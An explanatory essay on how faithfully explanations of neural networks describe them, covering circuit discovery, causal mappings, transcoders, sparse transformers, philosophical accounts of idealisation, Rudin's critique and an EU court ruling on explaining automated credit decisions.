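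They first looked for circuits, parts of a network that can do a task alone. They removed each possible combination of units and connections in turn and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

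This is partly because the labels depend on the threshold that separates "off" from "on". Suppose a unit's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. A threshold of 0.3 makes the unit an "or", and a threshold of 0.7 makes it an "and".

Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of units that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. This is far fewer than 45,543, but the counts are not directly comparable because the second search covered only two algorithms.

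Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Networks that had to compute several functions at once had fewer explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity. No network had exactly one labelled circuit.

XOR has only four basic inputs, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. Richer data might rule out more candidates, but Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes evidence of a related problem in large networks, where one search method finds markedly different circuits in a transformer when someone paraphrases the prompts that define the behaviour.

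Choosing the smallest explanation does not solve the problem, because no single explanation was simplest in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, which would require an explanation to account for the whole network and justify leaving out any part. They also consider whether a unique explanation is necessary. If two explanations both correctly predict what an intervention will do, an engineer can use either to control the network, but someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs still cannot tell.

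### Mappings that fit any algorithm

A step in an algorithm may correspond to a pattern across many hidden units. To test for this, researchers use a mapping that converts a layer's activity into a new set of values. They swap one of these values, convert the values back into activity and run the rest of the network. A method called distributed alignment search trains the mapping so that the network's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

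Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes trivial if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
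- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof works because the mapping can act like a lookup table. Since the activity identifies the input, a complicated enough mapping can compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, then set the activity so that the network outputs the same thing. The mapping itself then carries out the algorithm's computation. The result doesn't apply to Network A because "income only" and "job only" produce the same hidden values, which violates the second assumption.

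Odense and d'Avila Garcez addressed the same difficulty by requiring the map from network states to logical interpretations to preserve some structure. Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that the difficulty arises in practice as well as in theory. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate value records the order in which the names appear.

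They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a complicated mapping, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size under interventions, even though their weights were random. Untrained models cannot complete the sentences, so the fifth assumption is not needed in practice. After full training, the match was less close for the two smallest models. Linear mappings, in which each new value is a weighted sum of the old ones, came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model.

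The complicated mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from training. Testing with new content can therefore reveal that a mapping has only memorised its examples. Sutter and colleagues also advise using linear mappings if there is good reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists also usually restrict themselves to linear mappings. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a step of a computation non-linearly. But researchers have found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, so a linear mapping could miss a step that a network carries out.

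#### Linear mappings can mislead too

Restricting the mapping helps, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear mappings can find steps that a network does not use. Its first example is a false grammatical rule that the verb is singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman".

Suppose a network has an internal value g, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and another value v, which makes the next verb plural if it is positive. v is −1 for both words, and g has no effect on it. A linear mapping can describe the same activity by g and v − 2g, which are −1 and 1 for "the man". The intervention changes g to 1, the value for "the woman", and keeps v − 2g at 1, so v becomes 3 and the network produces a plural verb. This result suggests that gender determines the verb, but the mapping introduced that connection by combining v with g.

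The researchers call a false step of this kind a parasite feature. They found mappings that make Pythia models appear to follow the false rule. Nobody would seriously propose that rule, but their second example involves a more plausible one. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers correctly more than 99 percent of the time. A natural guess is that it computes a "carry" when the last digits add up to more than 9. If so, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

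The researchers did not find the carry with rotations, the most common kind of linear mapping. With a slightly more flexible linear mapping, they found two directions that gave the right changes under intervention. But when they deleted those directions, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1 percent. So the model seems to need these directions very little, although other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a deletion.

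Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness. Deleting a supposed step is a further check, since the network should do worse if it relies on that step.

Whether a parasite feature is a problem depends on its use. A direction that reliably lowers the answer by 10 is useful for controlling the model, but it misleads someone who wants to know how the model adds.

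### Replacing parts of a language model

For language models, extraction now usually means replacing parts of the network with readable components. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In each layer of a transformer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a small feedforward network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes it at each token. As in the networks Craven described, many neurons help represent several unrelated concepts, perhaps because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

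A sparse autoencoder separates such concepts by rewriting a layer's activity x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a feature, and a is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one time. Training reduces the difference between x and the sum while penalising active features. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. This describes what the activity contains at one point in the network, but not how the network computes the next step.

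*Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* describes transcoders as wider versions of an MLP with only a few features active at a time. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can take the MLP's place. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as good as sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing*. Each transcoder feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers. They replace all the MLPs with these features and call the result a replacement model. Their largest replacement for an 18-layer language model has 10 million features, about a hundred of which are active at each token.

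This replacement model's most likely next token matches the original's in 50 percent of cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The replacement also covers only part of the network, because it keeps the original attention heads.

#### What the error terms hide

Because the full replacement model often gives a different token, Ameisen and colleagues study a corrected version for each prompt. This local replacement model adds an error term equal to the MLP's output minus the transcoder's prediction. If the MLP outputs 1.0 and the transcoder predicts 0.7, the error term is 0.3. The local model also fixes the attention patterns at their values for that prompt.

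The local replacement model always gives exactly the original's output on its own prompt, regardless of the transcoder's quality. Even with a transcoder that always predicted 0, it would match the original's output, with an error term of 1.0 in this example, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* also distinguishes the full replacement from the local one, which preserves the original MLP outputs by adding the error back.

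Ameisen and colleagues use the local model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. One graph shows how the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for writing their first letters, and these support "DAG". Error terms appear in the graphs as nodes with no incoming connections, so a graph can show that they affected the output but not what produced them.

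The graphs also don't show what determines where the attention heads attend. The word "National" has little influence in the graph for "DAG", and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects attention. Removing minor nodes makes a graph about ten times smaller but reduces the behaviour it explains by 20 percent. Even then, the graph for a single prompt often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

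Ameisen and colleagues test mechanistic faithfulness by changing the strength of a feature in the original network and checking whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. The responses generally match the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

Such tests are necessary because a cross-layer transcoder can match a network's outputs while skipping some of its steps. Suppose a network's first MLP detects "a and b", and its second MLP combines the result with c. A transcoder feature in the first layer could detect "a and b and c" directly and supply the outputs of both MLPs. This would require one active feature instead of two, and the training penalty favours fewer active features. The explanation would then show one step where the network takes two. Blocking the first MLP's result before it reached the second would reveal the difference, because the network's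 output would change and the transcoder's would not.

#### Recent fidelity figures

Later studies report much higher agreement than 50 percent, but they replace different things and test them on different inputs.

| Study | What the readable features replace | Test inputs | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | All MLPs of an 18-layer model | Tokens predicted correctly with under 80% confidence | 50% |
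| *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) | MLPs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters | Prompts for memory tasks | 98.7% |
| *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) | Changes to the MLPs of a 7-billion-parameter model during training for reasoning | 5 million tokens of the model's own text | 90.8% |

The last figure looks less impressive given that the model from before the reasoning training, without any adapter, already agreed with the later model on 60.8 percent of tokens. Adding readable features, with an average of ten active at a time, raised this to 90.8 percent. Retraining the MLPs directly, without readable features, reached 91.5 percent. The adapters therefore capture nearly all of the change that MLPs can account for, but the rest of the model remains unexplained. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* also reports tests in which adapters replace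 only some of the layers, which shows whether each layer's adapter is accurate by itself or later layers correct its errors.

Some studies report a replacement score, the share of influence in an attribution graph that passes through readable features instead of error terms. This score does not measure how often the model would give the same token if the error terms were removed. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports scores of about 0.8 for transcoders trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features per layer for the Llama model. The transcoders account for 70 to 80 percent of the variation in the MLP outputs.

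The performance of image models also depends on how much of the network is replaced. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only its late layers, but its performance fell when they replaced all layers for all parts of the image.

### Language models with few connections

Another option is to train a language model whose own parts are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and kept most weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections.

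They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that performs it to a set standard, holding all other parts of the model at their average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well.

One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the right quotation mark. It has only 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

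1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects that there is a mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it selects the matching mark.

Gao and colleagues also deleted the circuits and left the rest of the model intact, and performance on the tasks fell sharply. The circuits are therefore necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient. "Sufficient" here means that a circuit gives the right answers well enough. As with extracted rules, it may still make different mistakes from the full model.

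A second circuit provides stronger evidence, because it led to a correct prediction about the full model. The circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two nested lists. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the whole text, so the signal weakens as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20. Gao and colleagues predicted that the full model would fail to close nested lists correctly when the lists were long. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

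These explanations cover a small part of what the models do. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, with about a day of work on each. The quotation circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes beyond single tasks by examining the weights one at a time, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an interpretable role, far more than in ordinary models.

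Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. They had difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They are also trying to use sparse models to explain existing ones. They train a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activity and an ordinary model's at each layer. They train the pair to reproduce the ordinary model's outputs even when some layers come from one model and some from the other. This test is demanding because the sparse model has to match the ordinary one at many points inside the network. The results so far are preliminary.

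### Using an explanation in a proof

An explanation of a network can also help to prove a lower limit on its accuracy, such as "at least 90 percent of answers are right". *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this on one-layer transformers that have no MLPs and pick the largest number from a short list.

The simplest proof of a network's accuracy runs the network on every input, which means about 16.8 million inputs for lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. This gives the exact accuracy but doesn't explain anything. A shorter proof uses an explanation of the network to treat many inputs together, and assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. The proven limit is close to the true accuracy if the explanation leaves out little that matters, and too low to be useful if it leaves out a lot.

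*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, because a good explanation gives a high limit with a short proof. A wrong explanation can't lead to a false limit, because the proof is about the network itself. Unlike a fidelity score, the result also covers untested inputs.

Many small, irregular errors add up when a proof has to assume the worst case. Suppose the largest number exceeds the next largest by 1, and the explanation leaves out five effects of at most 0.1 each. Together they can reduce this lead by at most 0.5, so the network is certainly right. With 20 such effects, the lead could shrink by 2 in the worst case, and the proof fails, even if the effects nearly always cancel out in practice. *Compact Proofs* identifies this as a key obstacle to extending such proofs to larger networks. One possible remedy is to accept estimates for typical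 cases instead of guarantees for the worst case.

### From features to rules

Turning features into rules requires relationships between features that hold across many prompts, but an attribution graph covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read these general relationships directly from the weights between features. This worked for the addition of small numbers, but the weights were often harder to interpret than the graphs because they include connections between features that rarely matter together.

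Older research went directly to general descriptions. In the 1990s, researchers grouped the hidden states of recurrent networks and described the networks as finite automata (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). For current language models, Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, connect sparse features with neurosymbolic methods that aim to turn a network's representations into rules a computer can run.

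Rules built on features can be wrong in two ways. For example, a rule might be that the next token is "Paris" if the features "capital city" and "France" are active. The model may give another token when both features are active, or a feature's name may not fit all the texts that activate it. A fidelity score calculated from the features' actual values does not reflect the second kind of error.

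## Must an explanation of a network be faithful to it?

d'Avila Garcez and Lamb hold that without high fidelity an apparently good explanation probably doesn't explain the network at all. Their reasons amount to an argument in four steps:

1. An explanation of a network makes a claim about that network.
2. The claim is wrong wherever the network behaves otherwise.
3. Fidelity measures how often this happens.
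4. So an explanation with low fidelity is not an explanation of that network.

If the argument works, a good explanation must have high fidelity. A stronger conclusion would be that the explanation with the highest fidelity is the best one. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb commit themselves only to the weaker conclusion. They want researchers to measure the fidelity of every method, but they rank a proof of soundness higher. They also list questions that a fidelity score cannot answer, such as whether the explanation is for an expert or a layperson, and whether the reader wants to understand a decision, dispute it or improve the system. Still, it is easy to assume the stronger conclusion when a study ranks methods by fidelity.

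### Testing the steps

The first step is true of anything offered as an explanation of a network, but not of rules meant to replace the network, which was Zhou's other goal. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) thinks that many so-called explanations should be called "summaries of predictions" instead. "The network refuses most people who have missed payments" is such a summary. It describes how the decisions relate to a feature without implying that the network uses that feature, whereas a lender who tells an applicant "we refused you because you missed payments" is claiming that the network does use it.

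The third step works only if the explanation predicts something. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network relies on. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Neither map predicts which label the network will give, so there are no matches to count. Someone first has to turn such an explanation into predictions, as CLEAR does by working out which change would flip a decision. The score then depends partly on how they do this.

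The last step, from "often wrong" to "not an explanation of that network", does not always follow, because low fidelity can have two causes. The rules may describe something else, such as the data or another network trained on that data, or they may describe only part of the right network. The rule "income and job → approve", with refusal as the default, has a fidelity of 75 percent to the loan network. Yet it correctly explains both approvals that it covers, and all the errors come from the default. The conclusion therefore holds only if fidelity is low on the inputs that the explanation makes a claim about.

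### Explanations that are false on purpose

Philosophers have mainly questioned the second step. Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that explanations of networks can work the same way.

One of his examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T (R is a constant). The law assumes that molecules take up almost no space and do not attract one another. The van der Waals equation allows for both effects. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a volume of 25 litres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 0.4 percent higher than the van der Waals equation. In half a litre, the difference is about 25 percent. Physicists know the conditions in which the law is accurate, and there its falsehood is even informative,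 because it shows that the forces between molecules hardly affect the pressure. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealisation.

Another example departs much further from the truth. Vampire bats that have fed share blood with bats that have not. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists model it as a repeated game between two bats, in which returning favours benefits a bat in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they remove the effects of chance and sexual reproduction, which would otherwise obscure the effect of returning favours.

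Fleisher uses these examples to answer what he calls the rationalisation objection. A student computes a different function from its teacher and sometimes gives a different output. Critics conclude that the student provides only a plausible story about the teacher, and Babic and colleagues (2021) call the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher accepts that the student differs in both ways but denies that this prevents understanding.

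In his view, idealisations make a model simple enough to grasp, mark what makes no difference to the result, and direct attention to one pattern among many. He argues that LIME's explanations have all these benefits. Each is a short weighted sum. For images, they grey out the regions that don't matter to the label. They cover only small changes to the input, which are the ones a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make.

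This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfect fidelity, but d'Avila Garcez and Lamb only demand high fidelity. Fleisher wants explanations of networks judged like other scientific models, partly by whether their predictions are right, which here means fidelity to the network in the range where the explanation is supposed to apply. So he disagrees with them less about the principle than about LIME, and that disagreement is largely empirical. He concedes that methods such as LIME and SHAP often name different features as the most important for the same decision, and that successful uses may be rare so far. He claims that nothing rules out success in principle, which is compatible with LIME's low scores in the CLEAR experiment.

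#### Which falsehoods are harmless

A false assumption can make a model easier to compute and still be a bad idealisation. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts the gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to measure the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, but that nitrogen from farms spread much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the limit later had to be removed.

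Sullivan's account of the distinction comes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result it explains. For example, a model of a thin gas can leave out the forces between molecules because they barely affect the pressure. But how far road pollution travels greatly affects how much pollution comes from roads, so a model that explains that amount may not distort the distance.

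By this standard, an explanation can be a good idealisation for one question and a bad one for another. LIME's linear model of the alarm network gave temperature three times the weight of pressure, which is correct for very small changes from that input. An engineer can therefore use it to find which reading the output is currently more sensitive to. But the linear model greatly overestimated how far the pressure would have to rise to set off the alarm, so an operator who used it to judge how far the pressure can safely rise would get a dangerous answer.

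Sullivan proposes two tests based on Strevens's idea, which she calls "map" and "elimination". The map test requires the explanation to give the network's output for every input, or 100 percent fidelity. The elimination test requires the network to make the same decision when any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant to that decision are removed.

Suppose the loan network approves someone with an income, a job and no debt. The explanation "income and job" implies that debt doesn't matter. If we give the applicant a debt, the network still approves, so the explanation passes. The explanation "income" implies that neither the job nor the debt matters. If we take away the job and add a debt, the network refuses, so this explanation fails.

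In 2024, Sullivan knew of no experimental test that captures elimination. However, a network needs a value for every input, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another. If the decision must stay the same for every possible replacement, elimination is the same as soundness, which Craven could check for simple networks in the 1990s. On this strict reading, the theory of idealisation requires soundness, the property that d'Avila Garcez and Lamb prefer to fidelity.

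Sullivan also considers a weaker version, in which a test only has to hold with a probability above some threshold. She thinks this could be enough to find faults in a network. But people who ask about a decision that affects them may want the actual reason for it rather than the most probable one.

Idealisation therefore changes the second step of the argument without refuting it. An explanation may differ from the network as long as the difference doesn't affect the answer to the reader's question. This makes fidelity harder to measure, because an average over all inputs gives every difference the same weight, whether or not it affects that answer.

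### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin objects to explaining an opaque model with a second model, at least for high-stakes decisions such as those about bail, parole and medical treatment. She argues that if an explanation were completely faithful to what a model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any less faithful explanation is wrong about some cases, so one that agrees with a network 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time. A reader who doesn't know which cases these are can't trust the explanation and so, Rudin concludes, can't trust the network either. She recommends using a model that people can read instead, because it provides its own explanation.

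#### When the explanation is perfect

The first half of the dilemma treats two descriptions of the same function as one description. The loan network's weights and the rule 2-of-{income, job, not debt} give the same output for every applicant, but only the rule is readable at a glance. Rudin could reply that the lender should then use the rule and discard the network, and for future decisions she would be right. But someone first has to find the rule, and extracting it from the network is one way. The rule also explains the network's past decisions, which matters to applicants the network refused.

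An explanation can also be free of errors and still be unable to replace the network. The rule "income and job → approve" is never wrong about the loan network, but a lender could not use it alone because it covers only two of the four kinds of applicant that the network approves. This rule is an exception to Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong", because her dilemma applies only to explanations that give an output for every input.

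Rudin objects that incomplete explanations can leave out so much that they make no sense, as the husky and flute maps do. A sound rule is less prone to this because it names conditions that are sufficient for the decision.

#### When the explanation is imperfect

Anyone who can run the network can check whether an explanation is among the tenth that are wrong about its output. They can run the network and the rules on the case in question and discard the explanation if the outputs differ. This answers only part of Rudin's worry, because rules that match the network's output can still give the wrong reason for it. The check also doesn't help an applicant, who usually can't run the network.

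Rudin's last inference, from distrust of the explanation to distrust of the network, is weaker. A hospital can compare a network's diagnoses with what patients later turn out to have, even if it distrusts the explanations. A bad explanation is a reason to distrust the network only if people trusted the network because of that explanation.

#### Whether a readable model is available

Rudin's advice depends on finding a readable model that predicts about as well as the network. She argues that accuracy and readability don't generally conflict, especially in tabular data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were simple.

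Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that courts in the United States use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors to predict whether someone will be arrested again. She reports that three rules about age and the number of past crimes, found with CORELS, are equally accurate. The rules are also less exposed to clerical mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1 percent chance of a typing error, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of forms contain at least one.

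The evidence for other kinds of data is less favourable. Fleisher notes that many developers think deep networks have a significant advantage in recognising images, translating and playing games. Rudin replies that image models can be made readable in some ways without losing accuracy. For language models, the closest attempt described above is the work of Gao and colleagues, who do not expect their sparse transformers to match the most capable models.

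How a readable model is trained can matter even for tabular data. On Craven and Shavlik's heart disease data, the trees that TREPAN extracted from the network were much more accurate than those that C4.5 learned directly from the data. This result shows that extraction can help produce the kind of model that Rudin recommends, though a modern rule-learning method might do better than C4.5 did in 1995.

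Rudin's advice is hardest to follow for people who don't choose the model. An auditor or a refused applicant has to deal with the network the lender uses. She points out that companies have a commercial reason to keep opaque models, since they can charge for each prediction from a secret model but would struggle to charge for predictions from three simple rules.

### Thirty refusals because of a postcode

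The argument that fidelity is necessary can be amended to meet these objections, but the stronger claim, that fidelity is the measure that matters, fails in ordinary cases.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender. The network refuses 200 because of their income and debts. It also refuses all 40 applicants from one postcode. Ten of these are among the 200, so the network refuses another 30 only because of their postcode. Someone extracts rules that describe the effect of income and debts perfectly but do not mention postcodes.

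| Applicants | Number | Network refuses | Rules refuse | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the postcode | 40 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| From elsewhere | 960 | 190 | 190 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 230 | 200 | 97% |

The rules have a fidelity of 97 percent, but an auditor cannot learn from them whether the lender treats people differently because of where they live.

The usual checks on the overall score don't reveal the problem. Agreement by chance would be 66.2 percent, so kappa is still 0.91, and with 1,000 applicants the margin of error is only about one percentage point. The direction of the errors is a better clue, because in all 30 mismatches the rules approve an applicant the network refuses. The problem is obvious in the table, but only to someone who has already thought of dividing the applicants by postcode.

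Now suppose a second set of rules includes "lives in this postcode → refuse" but has a slightly wrong income limit, so it disagrees with the network about 50 applicants from other postcodes. Its fidelity is 95 percent. It scores worse overall than the first set, but it is much more useful to the auditor because it includes the feature the auditor is looking for. A bank that wants to forecast how many loans it will make next month might still prefer the first set.

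This case doesn't count against requiring fidelity, because the first set of rules misleads the auditor by being unfaithful to the network for the 40 people in the postcode. The third step of the argument is correct that fidelity measures how often an explanation is wrong, but that frequency is a poor guide to how much the errors matter.

#### The right answers with the wrong features

An explanation can also name a feature that the network doesn't use. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Since both features correlate with race in the available data, a rule that mentions race could imitate such a model fairly well. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake with COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did as well. Rudin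 replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with the other two features. Her argument shows that ProPublica's model couldn't establish what COMPAS uses, but not that COMPAS is fair.

For the lender, a better test is to change an applicant's postcode, keep everything else the same and run the network again. The decision changes for 30 of the 40 people from the postcode. This is Sullivan's elimination test applied to a feature that the first set of rules treats as irrelevant, and the rules fail it for those 30 people. The same test would show whether a model uses race, if race is one of its inputs.

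An auditor may also need to know what the postcode stands for. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb report that many companies removed features such as gender and race from their systems as a precaution after the EU's data protection regulation. Other features that correlate with them can keep the decisions biased, so removing the protected features may only hide a bias that extracted rules could otherwise have revealed. A faithful rule would show that the network refuses people from a certain postcode, but the auditor would need other data to find out that, for example, most of them belong to an ethnic minority.

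People who want a network to look fair can choose summaries that mislead, and a high overall fidelity is no protection against this.

### What satisfies users

Readers usually can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because that requires knowing how the network behaves. They can tell whether it is clear and plausible, but an unfaithful explanation can be both.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies, LIME's explanations made people less likely to trust a bad classifier because they correctly showed that it relied on snow. If LIME had highlighted the animals instead, the participants would probably have mistakenly trusted the classifier more.

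Sullivan also cites mixed findings about how people respond to explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that explanations can manipulate users' trust. Mittelstadt and colleagues (2019) reported that users found LIME and SHAP unintuitive, but participants in Schneider and Vlachos's (2023) study could pick out what was relevant to a model's decision. Trust and ease of use are worth measuring but are not evidence of fidelity. A more direct test would be to ask people to predict the network's decisions on new cases, some with the explanation and some without.

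The way researchers present explanations can also mislead. Rudin criticises showing a saliency map only for the correct label. If the maps for all the labels look alike, the correct label's map will look convincing even when the network is always wrong.

Trust can also mean different things. Sullivan notes that patients often trust a doctor's diagnosis without understanding it, and d'Avila Garcez and Lamb think some patients are happy without any explanation. An unfaithful explanation wouldn't increase this kind of trust, and it would give the patient a false belief about how the system works.

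Fidelity becomes more important when users are meant to correct the system. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb want users to be able to accept a network's output but reject the reasons given for it, so that their feedback can change the network. Tran and colleagues also want users to be able to question a system and intervene in it. If the stated reason isn't what produced the output, a user who rejects it is correcting something the network never did. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb also criticise current interactive machine learning where it would replace sound statistical evaluation with users' subjective judgements.

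### What a court requires

A refused applicant who wants to challenge the decision needs the stated reasons to be the real ones. Fleisher makes this point about moral justification. If a lender tells someone that their income was too low, but the decision depended on something else, the lender has not given them the explanation they are owed, even if the stated reason sounds reasonable.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) considered a similar legal problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. But according to the Vienna court that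 referred the case, the information she received, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment it was supposed to explain.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an automated system alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court ruled that they can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, and it must make clear which of their personal data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. If the agency's actual assessment differed from the one it disclosed to CK, the agency has to explain how it arrived at the actual one.

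The words "actually applied" require something like faithfulness, and "concise" requires something like compactness. The judgment doesn't mention fidelity scores. Rules that match 97 percent of a lender's decisions would probably not satisfy the judgment for the 30 people in the example above, because the rules leave out the lender's use of their address.

The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to what CLEAR measures. A lender could meet such a requirement without describing the network's hidden units, so the explanation wouldn't have to be mechanistically faithful. But it would have to be right about the change this applicant needs, which a high average fidelity does not guarantee. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the duty slightly more broadly, as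 explaining which data the system used and how it used them.

CK also had no way to check whether the agency's explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed giving her a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have checked whether the explanation fitted those scores too, which would have been a kind of fidelity test. But such a list can contain other people's data, and the agency claimed that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company with such objections must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see.
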